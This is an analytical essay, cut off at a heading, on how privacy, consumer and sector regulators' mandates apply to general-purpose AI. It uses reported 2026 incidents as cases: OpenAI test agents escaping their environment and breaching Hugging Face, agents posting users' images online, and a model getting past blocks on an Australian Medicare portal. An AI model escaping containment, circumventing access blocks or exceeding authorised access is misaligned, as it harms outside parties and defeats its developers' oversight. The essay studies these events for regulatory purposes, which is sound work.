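# Regulators with narrow legal mandates and general-purpose AI: what privacy, consumer and sector law can and cannot reach

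## What a regulator's mandate is and how general-purpose AI strains it

Many governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies set up for other purposes. Data protection authorities, such as Italy's Garante or Ireland's Data Protection Commission, enforce privacy law. Consumer agencies pursue misleading or unfair business conduct, and sector regulators supervise single fields such as banking, medicines or aviation. These bodies now deal with AI companies under laws that often predate chatbots. Each body's mandate, meaning the purposes and powers the law gives it, determines what it can do.

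A public authority may do only what the law permits, whereas a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this rule bluntly in *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), a case about how political candidates may recover money they lend to their own campaigns. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress authorises it by statute. The election commission had added a 20-day repayment deadline by regulation, and the Court treated that deadline as wholly dependent on the underlying statute, so that it would fall if the statute did. The same principle applies outside the United States. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021), a guide for public authorities in Wales, requires a decision to stay within the scope of the power behind it.

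Roberts's wording is a little too strong as a description of practice. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out that some agency actions have stood without specific authorisation, for instance where Congress had long gone along with an executive practice. Still, a regulator seems unlikely to fine a company or halt a product based on custom alone.

### The five parts of a mandate

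The statement that a regulator "covers AI" means little until one takes its mandate apart. A mandate has five parts:

- the trigger, which is the fact that must be present before the regulator may act, such as the processing of personal data or an injury to consumers;
- the people or interests that the law protects;
- the companies that the law covers;
- the timing of the powers, that is, whether the regulator can step in before harm occurs or only afterwards;
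- the remedies, meaning what the regulator can order, or ask a court to order.

All five have to fit the same case. A regulator with the power to impose large fines cannot use it if the trigger is absent.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is a simple example of a regulator with a mandate, and it doesn't involve AI. The agency deals with thousands of household goods, including cribs, lawn mowers and cigarette lighters. Its founding law, from 1972, defines its basic authority, including its power to set standards, ban products and pursue recalls, according to the CPSC's *Regulations Laws Standards*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes how that authority works.

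The law covers "consumer products", meaning articles, or components of them, that somebody makes or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use. Courts read the phrase broadly because the law is about safety, but a federal appeals court in Washington held that occasional sales to consumers are not enough and that there must be significant marketing to them. A compulsory recall also requires a "substantial product hazard", such as a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, so a hammer does not qualify merely because someone could break a finger by misusing it.

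The law protects the public from unreasonable risks of injury. Someone who loses money to a false advertisement is also harmed, but must turn to a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission. The law covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and sellers, who must report at once when they have information pointing to a substantial hazard.

The CPSC does most of its work after a product has gone on sale. It can act earlier by writing binding safety rules, and manufacturers must test and certify products covered by those rules before selling them. But the law usually makes the agency defer to voluntary standards, which industry groups largely write. Its remedies include stopping distribution, warning the public, and having the company repair, replace or refund the product. It can also seek injunctions and civil penalties in court. The agency prefers to negotiate recalls because ordering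 one normally requires a hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court.

### General-purpose models and their dangers

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The same model may draft a loan letter, summarise a patient's file and write software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves.

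Much of the concern about frontier models is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Catastrophic misuse means that people use a model to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's instructions or limits and the developer fails to prevent or stop it. Either can begin with a product the public already has. Loss of control can also begin during internal use, when the developer trains, tests or runs a model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

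### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a loss of control of this internal kind harmed an outside company. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are systems that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.

According to OpenAI (2026), it was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a research prototype never meant for release. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the most the models could do. Without being told to attack anyone, the agents got out of the test environment and targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of the test's answers.

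About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to California's court filing, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) gives a timeline of 9 to 13 July. Published durations differ because some cover the whole campaign and others cover only the activity inside Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the campaign at about four and a half days and the activity inside Hugging Face at about two and a half.

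The agents accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. Dubach notes that they also reached an internal database, service credentials, production systems and a few code repositories. OpenAI later found that they had also entered four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

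Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and shut it down. The company announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement, began to investigate a breach in its own systems on 19 July, and realised only on 20 July that the two breaches were the same incident. It said so publicly the next day. In its announcement, OpenAI credits its own security team with finding the anomalous activity internally. That may be true of the breach in OpenAI's research systems, but by then Hugging Face had caught the intrusion into its own.

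The harm was small compared with what people fear from frontier models, but the incident is a useful example because it has the features that older mandates handle badly.

### Why the fit is poor

Legislators usually divide regulatory work by field or by type of harm, but a general-purpose model can fall under several of these divisions at once. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, mentions uses of AI in banking, medical diagnosis and pharmaceutical research. A banking supervisor can question a bank about the model it has bought, and a medicines regulator can question a drug company about the same model. Each regulator sees only one use, and neither has clear authority to examine the model itself, let alone the laboratory where its developer trains the next one.

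A regulator whose powers start with a sale or an injury also comes too late for a danger that arises in testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own technical account, that before the breach the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. But no customer had the prototype, so none could complain about it. GPT-5.6 Sol did reach the market, and a product regulator might examine it there, but the version on the market has its safeguards on, unlike the version that took part in the attack.

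Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was not harmed as a buyer of OpenAI's services. The case also does not appear to be a privacy violation on its face, since the five customer datasets had names and files that suggested test problems and solutions. The California Attorney General argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. If that is right, everyone online is at risk, whether or not they have ever used OpenAI's products or appeared in its training data.

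Congress never meant the CPSC to handle such an incident, but if somebody had asked it to, its mandate would have failed to fit in several ways. The prototype was not for sale to consumers, so it would not have triggered the agency's authority. The harm was unauthorised access to computers, and the agency protects people from injury. Its reporting duties fall on firms that make and sell consumer products, and a recall does nothing about a model that no one has bought. A court could interpret "product" to include software, but the agency would still have no injury to address and nothing to recall.

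Older mandates can still be useful for AI. At least eight American states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Those cases involve a product on the market and alleged injuries to its users, which is the kind of situation consumer law is designed for. The less a case resembles that situation, the harder it is to apply an older mandate to it.

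### Three kinds of shortfall

When a regulator does nothing about an AI danger, people often say it "lacks the power". That phrase can describe three different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In some cases no agency has the legal power to address a problem, but establishing that requires looking at the whole government rather than a single agency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes a list of products outside its jurisdiction. Cars and trucks fall to the Department of Transportation, and food and drugs mainly to the Food and Drug Administration. The CPSC's lack of power over faulty trucks makes no one less safe, because another agency regulates them. Voluntary standards come closer to a true gap. The CPSC cannot bring an enforcement action against a company simply for ignoring one, although it may consider the lapse when deciding whether a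 product is hazardous. The same problem arises where no statute covers a developer's internal use of AI. An official may learn of a reckless test and find that the developer has broken no rule. Only a legislature can fix that, as California has tried to do for some dangers with its law on frontier developers.

In other cases the power exists, but it is unclear which authority holds it, or the wrong authority acts. Lawyers call a particular authority's power to decide a case its competence. The CPSC, for example, lists child car seats under the highway safety regulator, but adds that it may share jurisdiction over them and warns readers not to rely on the list for legal determinations. This doubt probably does little harm with car seats, but it can do a lot when a large AI company is involved, because the company can contest the authority's right to hear the case before anyone considers the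 facts. In the Hugging Face incident, the break-in was clearly a matter for criminal investigators, and the same list assigns cybercrime to the FBI. But no agency on the list is an obvious place to take the separate question of whether OpenAI should have been running such a test in such conditions. A clearer statute or a court ruling could settle which authority is competent, but more money would not.

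Finally, an authority can have a clear power but lack the staff, skill or information to use it. The CPSC may enter factories and warehouses to inspect consumer products, but it lacks the resources to check them all and concentrates on imports. For other products, it relies heavily on companies to report hazards, which works only if they know what has happened and tell the agency.

Neither condition was secure in July 2026. OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company commissioned two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during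 testing, and that it answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. According to the same complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. No court has yet tested these claims, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will keep sharing information.

A regulator may lack information because it lacks the legal power to obtain it. A bigger budget would help the regulator understand what a developer hands over, but to make the developer hand over more, it needs a right to inspect or a duty on the company to report.

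## Personal data as the condition for acting

European data protection authorities can already enter a company's premises, make it hand over documents and order it to stop using data, even if nobody has been hurt. These powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The authorities can use them only where personal data is processed.

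### What sets the GDPR in motion

Under Article 2, the regulation covers any automated processing of personal data, as well as paper records kept in a filing system. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name identifies someone directly, while an account number, a location or a combination of traits may do so indirectly. A person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available.

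The EU's Court of Justice has read the definition of personal data broadly. In *Breyer* (2016) it held that a dynamic IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to identify the visitor. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them can also be personal data. The definition does not cover information about companies, dead people or people nobody can identify.

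"Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A company outside the EU is covered if it offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The main exceptions are private household activities, police work (which has its own EU law) and matters outside EU law, such as national security.

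This condition is easy to meet. A developer that trains a model on web pages containing people's names is processing personal data before it has a product or a customer. The GDPR can therefore apply to internal use, which a consumer product law does not cover.

### What an authority can then do

Article 58 gives every authority the same set of powers. It can:

- order a company to provide any information it needs, carry out audits, and obtain access to data, equipment and premises;
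- warn a company that processing it plans is likely to break the law;
- order it to bring its processing into line within a set time;
- limit the processing or ban it, temporarily or for good;
- order the company to erase data;
- impose a fine.

Fines for violating the basic principles or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. The maximum is half as high for breaches of duties such as reporting a data leak, but the higher maximum applies to a company that ignores an authority's order.

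A ban on processing personal data is probably more effective against a chatbot than a fine. A ban can take effect at once, while a fine can take years of investigation and appeals. A chatbot has to process what people type in order to answer, and they type in personal data such as their names, illnesses and family quarrels. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists further uses of this data, including personalising the service and preventing fraud. If an authority forbids all this processing for users in its country, OpenAI cannot lawfully run the service there. Italy's Garante issued such an order in March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks.

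The ban does less to constrain the chatbot's developer. OpenAI could keep training its next model in the United States while Italians had no access to the chatbot, as long as it did not use their data. A company with little business in Europe may not comply at all. Several European authorities imposed large fines on Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face recognition service from photographs on the web, but the company maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it.

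A ban can also stop processing that makes people safer. OpenAI's policy includes monitoring user input to prevent misuse. That monitoring can help detect a customer asking for help with a weapon, and it involves personal data just as the chatbot's answers do.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Training on people's data is processing, and so is a conversation with a user. The model itself, a file of billions of numbers adjusted in training, is harder to classify. If the file contains personal data, storing or copying it is also processing, and an authority could order the company to erase it. If it doesn't, the authority can deal only with the training data and the model's output.

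Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, contain no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. According to the paper, the trained model contains numbers that capture how tokens relate to one another, but no record about a person, and it assembles a name afresh when it produces one. The authority knew that researchers can sometimes recover training text from a model, but did not think such attacks proved that the model stores personal data, partly because of the effort they can take. It concluded that merely storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and that people can assert their rights over a model's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. It also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else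 trained unlawfully.

The point about effort looks weak. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how about $200 of queries to ChatGPT recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text, some with people's contact details, mainly by telling the chatbot to repeat one word forever. A developer can block a particular method, as OpenAI did with this one, but the text was evidently recoverable.

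The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities sit together, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at Ireland's request. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous in every case, and that authorities must examine each one. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant;
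- the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Both tests consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document its case, for example by showing how it selected and cleaned its data and how well the model resisted known attacks. The Board said that where a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may go as far as ordering it to erase the model, if that is proportionate. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful.

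The Board's view carries more weight than Hamburg's, because an authority that departs from such an opinion can face a procedure in which the Board's decision is binding. Under the Board's view, authorities still have to work out the answer for each model.

Later rulings have not removed the doubt. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU body had removed names from data but kept the means to restore them. The Court of Justice held that such data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A company that downloads a model and cannot extract anyone's details from it might make the same argument about the model. In November 2025 two courts split on a similar question in copyright law. The High Court in London held that an image model's parameters were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training. A week later, a Munich court found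 that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. Neither case was about privacy, and the Munich ruling was open to appeal.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would change the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if another company can. The package would also confirm that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent, to develop and operate AI. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it went further than the Court had. Privacy International's *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, from September 2026, also lists proposals to narrow the definition among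 the risks facing British law.

All these positions depend on whether a model can leak facts about people, not on its other capabilities. If a developer removed all personal data from its training data, the finished model would fall outside the GDPR, however good it was at hacking.

### The ChatGPT images and the Australian portal

Two incidents involving OpenAI's internal agents became public one day apart in September 2026. A privacy authority could do a lot about one and very little about the other.

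On 25 September, OpenAI updated *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its public page on its review of what its agents have done. The company acknowledged that agents had posted ChatGPT users' uploaded images to image-hosting sites, in 53 instances found so far. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," it wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies have helped OpenAI remove most of the images.

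An authority would first have to establish that the images are personal data. Before training, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers, and it says it can no longer connect an image with an account. These steps do not make a photograph anonymous, because a recognisable face can identify a person regardless of who uploaded it. A computer-generated landscape probably identifies no one. According to Constantin, OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the figure of 53 counts images or users. Reporters cannot compel OpenAI to answer, but an authority with competence over the case could order it to produce the images.

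If some of the images do show recognisable people, posting them disclosed personal data, and disclosure is processing under the GDPR. The GDPR forbids companies to use data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it, and OpenAI has more or less conceded that this use was incompatible. The posting was probably also a personal data breach, which includes a security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure. A company must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Digital Omnibus would allow 96 hours and require a report only where the risk is high, and a company might well decide that 53 unlisted links do not pose a high risk.

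Where the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. OpenAI's privacy measures make this difficult. Lin (2026), in *ChatGPT用戶圖片為何外流？*, a Taiwanese news report that cites the photography site PetaPixel, says that OpenAI cannot notify the users because it has cut the link between the pictures and their accounts. The GDPR permits a public announcement where individual notice would take disproportionate effort, but no one would learn from an announcement that a picture was theirs. Privacy International makes the more general point that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data weaken once a company cannot tell what personal data it holds.

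The authority could also ask what legal basis OpenAI had for training on the images. The Brussels Times reports that the users had agreed to it, while Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, writes that they had not opted out. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so not opting out does not count as consent. A company may instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it must then show that the users' interests do not override them.

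Even so, the images are a small part of what left OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises the same update, in which OpenAI said that the vast majority of the data its agents sent out did not come from users. Some of this non-user data may still be personal, since text from the web often contains names. But where the agents sent out test questions or code that identify nobody, a privacy authority has no grounds to act.

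The Australian incident began on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), when OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that after a government website repeatedly blocked the model's requests, it got around the blocks and into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said it accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

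Albanese said nobody believed the agent had accessed any personal information, though the investigation was continuing. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, described the material as aggregated medical statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email from OpenAI to the agency that runs the portal, in which the company reported no sign that its model had reached patients' records, personal details or login credentials. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own agent, but the Australian government has published nothing that contradicts it.

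There is more doubt about whether the agent broke in at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login. However, OpenAI said in its email that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, which suggests something closer to a hack.

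The GDPR does not govern an Australian portal, but Australia's Privacy Act similarly applies only to information about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. National spending totals do not normally fit that description, though exceptions are possible. In 2017 researchers at the University of Melbourne showed that they could identify patients in billing records that the health department had published without names. Those were records of individual patients, however, and statistics would have to be very finely divided to carry the same risk.

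A privacy authority can therefore do little about the unauthorised access, the files written to a server and the delay, which are the facts that angered the Australian government. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age, but sent its email only on 10 September, 83 days after the event, to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Even in Europe, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline would not have covered such a case, because it applies only to breaches of personal data. Albanese named cyber security and AI agencies and his own department as members of the taskforce that would review the incident, but not the privacy regulator.

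This outcome owed much to chance. Information Age reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If it had succeeded and the data had concerned identifiable patients, privacy law would have applied, even though the agent's conduct would have been much the same.

### What falls outside

The Medicare files are an example of non-personal data, information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Much of what matters about frontier models involves such data. A developer can train a model on virus genomes, protein structures or chemical reactions without processing any personal data. Computer code is a mixed case, because programmers leave their names and email addresses in it. An authority could make a developer remove those, but the resulting model would be just as good at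 finding security flaws.

General-purpose models seldom fall entirely outside the GDPR, because their training data usually include large parts of the web. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidance on mixed datasets, where personal and non-personal data are inextricably linked, the GDPR's duties apply to the whole set, even if the personal part is small. This gives authorities grounds to act but does not widen what they may demand. The GDPR's principles require a company to process data lawfully, fairly and openly, to use no more than it needs, and to keep the data accurate and secure, and a company may do all of this while building a model that can help design a pathogen.

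Attacks on other people's systems are also outside privacy authorities' reach unless those systems hold personal records, and a power station's controls may hold none. *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”* (Zheng, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese law professor, describes the research group Transluce's findings on AI agents that were looking for ordinary information. When normal requests failed, the agents tried to break into a university's digital library, a statistics website called Data USA and Australian public data services. Transluce did not see any of these attempts succeed. If one had, whether privacy authorities could act would have depended on whether the system held personal records.

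### How far security duties and impact assessments reach

The GDPR arguably reaches some of these dangers indirectly. Article 32 requires a company to secure the personal data it holds, in proportion to the risk. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and those rights go beyond privacy. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority then has up to eight weeks to advise, or fourteen in complex cases, and can use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing.

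The security duty gives an authority some power in the case of the ChatGPT images. OpenAI let agents with access to outside services work in an environment that contained users' pictures. An authority could find this inadequate and order OpenAI to contain its agents better, which would also protect outsiders. But OpenAI could also comply by removing users' data from that environment. The agents could then still get into a statistics portal, and the authority would have no further ground to object.

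Impact assessments have the advantage of coming before the harm, but the company has to assess only its processing of personal data. If a model learns how to attack computer networks from manuals and code, the names elsewhere in its training data have little to do with the danger. An authority that used those names as grounds to demand an assessment of hacking ability could be challenged for exceeding its mandate. The company also makes the first judgement of how high the risk is, and it need not send the assessment to anyone if it concludes that it has the risk under control.

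Minssen, Fenwick and Jurcys (2026) argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that AI agents make data protection law harder to apply. In their view, consent and purpose limitation, the rule that ties the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an agent will set out to do. They also argue that the distinction between personal and non-personal data collapses when an agent draws on so much context.

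The first argument is persuasive about prevention, because nobody who agreed to let ChatGPT learn from a picture could have foreseen that an agent would post it on another website, and OpenAI did not foresee it either. But "obsolete" goes too far, because the GDPR places its duties on the company that decides why and how to use the data, and an agent's unpredictability does not obviously excuse that company. Purpose limitation is still a clear standard for judging the posting afterwards.

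The second argument, if correct, would bring more cases within the authorities' reach. An agent that combines individually harmless details until they identify one person has produced personal data, so the law applies. Privacy International also warns of this "mosaic effect". But the effect only occurs when the details are about people, and as far as anyone has found, the agent in the Medicare portal obtained only statistics.

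## Countries that made data protection authorities responsible for AI

Some governments have made their data protection authority a supervisor of AI, or plan to, with duties that apply even when no personal data is involved. Brazil's pending bill would go furthest. Ireland and the Netherlands have given their authorities part of the job. South Korea and Italy gave AI supervision to other public bodies, although their privacy authorities had already acted against chatbots.

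Countries that choose a privacy body usually do so because it is independent of the government, already has staff and has experience with the same technology companies.

### Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the LGPD, a privacy law that closely resembles the GDPR. Bill 2338/2023 would add a general law on AI and create a national system of AI regulation, with the ANPD as coordinator and the sector regulators as members. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 without a roll call, and three senators recorded their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*.

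The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reproduces the bill's main articles in its proposals for amending it. Article 47 would make the coordinator a "residual regulator", with full power to make rules, inspect and punish in any economic activity that has no regulator, whether or not the activity involves personal data. A company that develops general-purpose models belongs to no regulated sector, so the ANPD would probably be its regulator in Brazil. The ANPD could also audit high-risk AI systems and, together with the other members, set the procedure for reporting serious incidents.

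Sector regulators would take precedence over the data protection authority on technical questions in their own markets and would decide which uses there count as high-risk. The Senate's text exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which would leave out much of a developer's internal use.

Data Privacy Brasil argues that the bill creates conflicts of jurisdiction between the coordinator and the sector regulators, and wants the ANPD to have an explicit duty to keep their rules consistent. Its *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) introduces a legal opinion on how a regulator that fills gaps can also set guidelines for regulators with their own fields. The conflicts could arise soon, because sector bodies are already regulating AI. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026),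 a law firm's survey, describes a resolution by the Federal Council of Medicine that forbids AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The telecommunications regulator has written eight principles for AI into its binding rules.

In its May 2024 comments on the bill, *PL 2338*, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, called itself the most suitable body to lead AI regulation, citing its mandate to protect a constitutional right and its technical and regulatory expertise. It also asked legislators to give the coordinator's directors fixed terms and to bar ministries from giving the coordinator orders. A Senate committee's draft named the ANPD as coordinator the following month. According to DataGuidance's *Brazil*, one aim was to make regulation less uneven in sectors that use AI but have no regulator.

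Brazil's AI bill is not yet law. The official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), shows that it went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. TozziniFreire reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026, which did not take place. In June Motta said that the text was still being drafted and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

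The ANPD's role also depends on a second bill, PL 6237/2025, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025. Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose bills that reorganise executive bodies, so a senator's bill that gives the ANPD new duties is open to challenge. The IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), a paper from the Brazilian bar institute, treats the two bills as parts of one scheme. Under PL 6237/2025, a new council would set general policy and the ANPD would supervise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The criteria for high-risk AI would include the risk of systemic harm to cybersecurity, which goes well beyond privacy.

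The ANPD has so far acted under other laws. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to suspend a new privacy policy that let the company train AI on personal data from its platforms, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for non-compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* notes that the ANPD had found evidence of LGPD violations and preliminary signs of harm to users. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but it upheld the order on 10 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

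The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after approving a compliance plan, so the order delayed Meta's use of Brazilian data for about two months. Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more precisely and tell people about their right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Since then the ANPD has run a sandbox, a scheme in which selected companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Its three participants work on railway management, medical AI and security for AI agents, and none develops frontier models. The ANPD has also taken on work outside classical privacy law. Under a decree on criminal content online, it plans to question app stores about apps that generate or alter intimate images (*Nota Informativa 4*, 2026).

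Chile's AI bill would also make a new data protection agency responsible for supervision and sanctions. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The law that creates the agency was due to take effect only in December 2026, so legislators could not have chosen the agency for its staff or experience.

### Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has the most experience with the major technology companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI all have their main EU establishments in Ireland, which makes the DPC their lead privacy regulator in the EU, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*.

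Ireland chose to have existing regulators each supervise AI in their own field under the EU AI Act, the 2024 European law on AI, rather than give the job to a single AI regulator. It calls this a distributed model. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is one of 15 competent authorities, according to its *What we do*. The government named several of them, along with a central coordinating authority, on 16 September 2025, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. The advantage is that a bank or a medical device maker deals with a regulator that already knows its business. The disadvantage is that a general-purpose model may concern many of the 15 without being the main responsibility of any, and the European Commission, not Ireland, enforces the AI Act's rules for such models.

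Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is responsible under the AI Act for certain prohibited practices and certain high-risk systems. It is also a notified body for some high-risk systems, which means it checks them against the rules before they go on sale. Separately, it is one of nine Irish authorities with powers under the Act to protect fundamental rights, in its case the right to data protection.

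Much of this is not yet in operation. Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 came partly into force on 31 July 2026, but the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) FAQ page, *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, refers to "forthcoming legislation" that will provide for supervision and enforcement powers. For now, the DPC's power over AI companies comes mainly from the GDPR.

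Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has regulated AI more through talks with companies than through penalties. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, which is separate from its handling of complaints and formal inquiries. Under supervision, a company shows the DPC a planned product, usually with a risk assessment, and the DPC points out problems before any processing begins. The report describes this as a voluntary, "quasi-regulatory sandbox" intended to influence the design of products before they reach the European market.

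Staff read thousands of pages of briefings and compliance documents for the review, which covers around 180 AI products and services, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Most of the recent work concerns generative AI. Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, told a conference in May that AI made up 25% of the authority's engagement with companies and that generative products made up 79% of that, Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

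Transparency was the most prominent issue, and Woollacott writes that it came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, though these are closer to recommendations because the process is voluntary. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, for example because fraudsters might evade a detection system once they knew it existed. The DPC answered that companies must still explain the processing beforehand, even if they explain it afterwards. The other main concern was companies' reliance on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training AI. The report also covers people's right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions.

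Companies have tended to make modest changes. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* says that Etsy, an online marketplace, added a link and a reference to how long it keeps data after the DPC raised concerns about its chatbot. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes how Meta gave people clearer information about a face recognition feature that detects advertisements misusing celebrities' pictures. These changes help users but have little bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

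A voluntary process probably works better when the company knows that the regulator can go further. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) got Meta to pause plans to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and started court proceedings that led X to suspend using some personal data for its chatbot Grok. GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines* also mentions inquiries into AI training by Google and Meta. In 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's training of generative AI, according to the timeline in its *Annual Report 2025*.

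### The Netherlands

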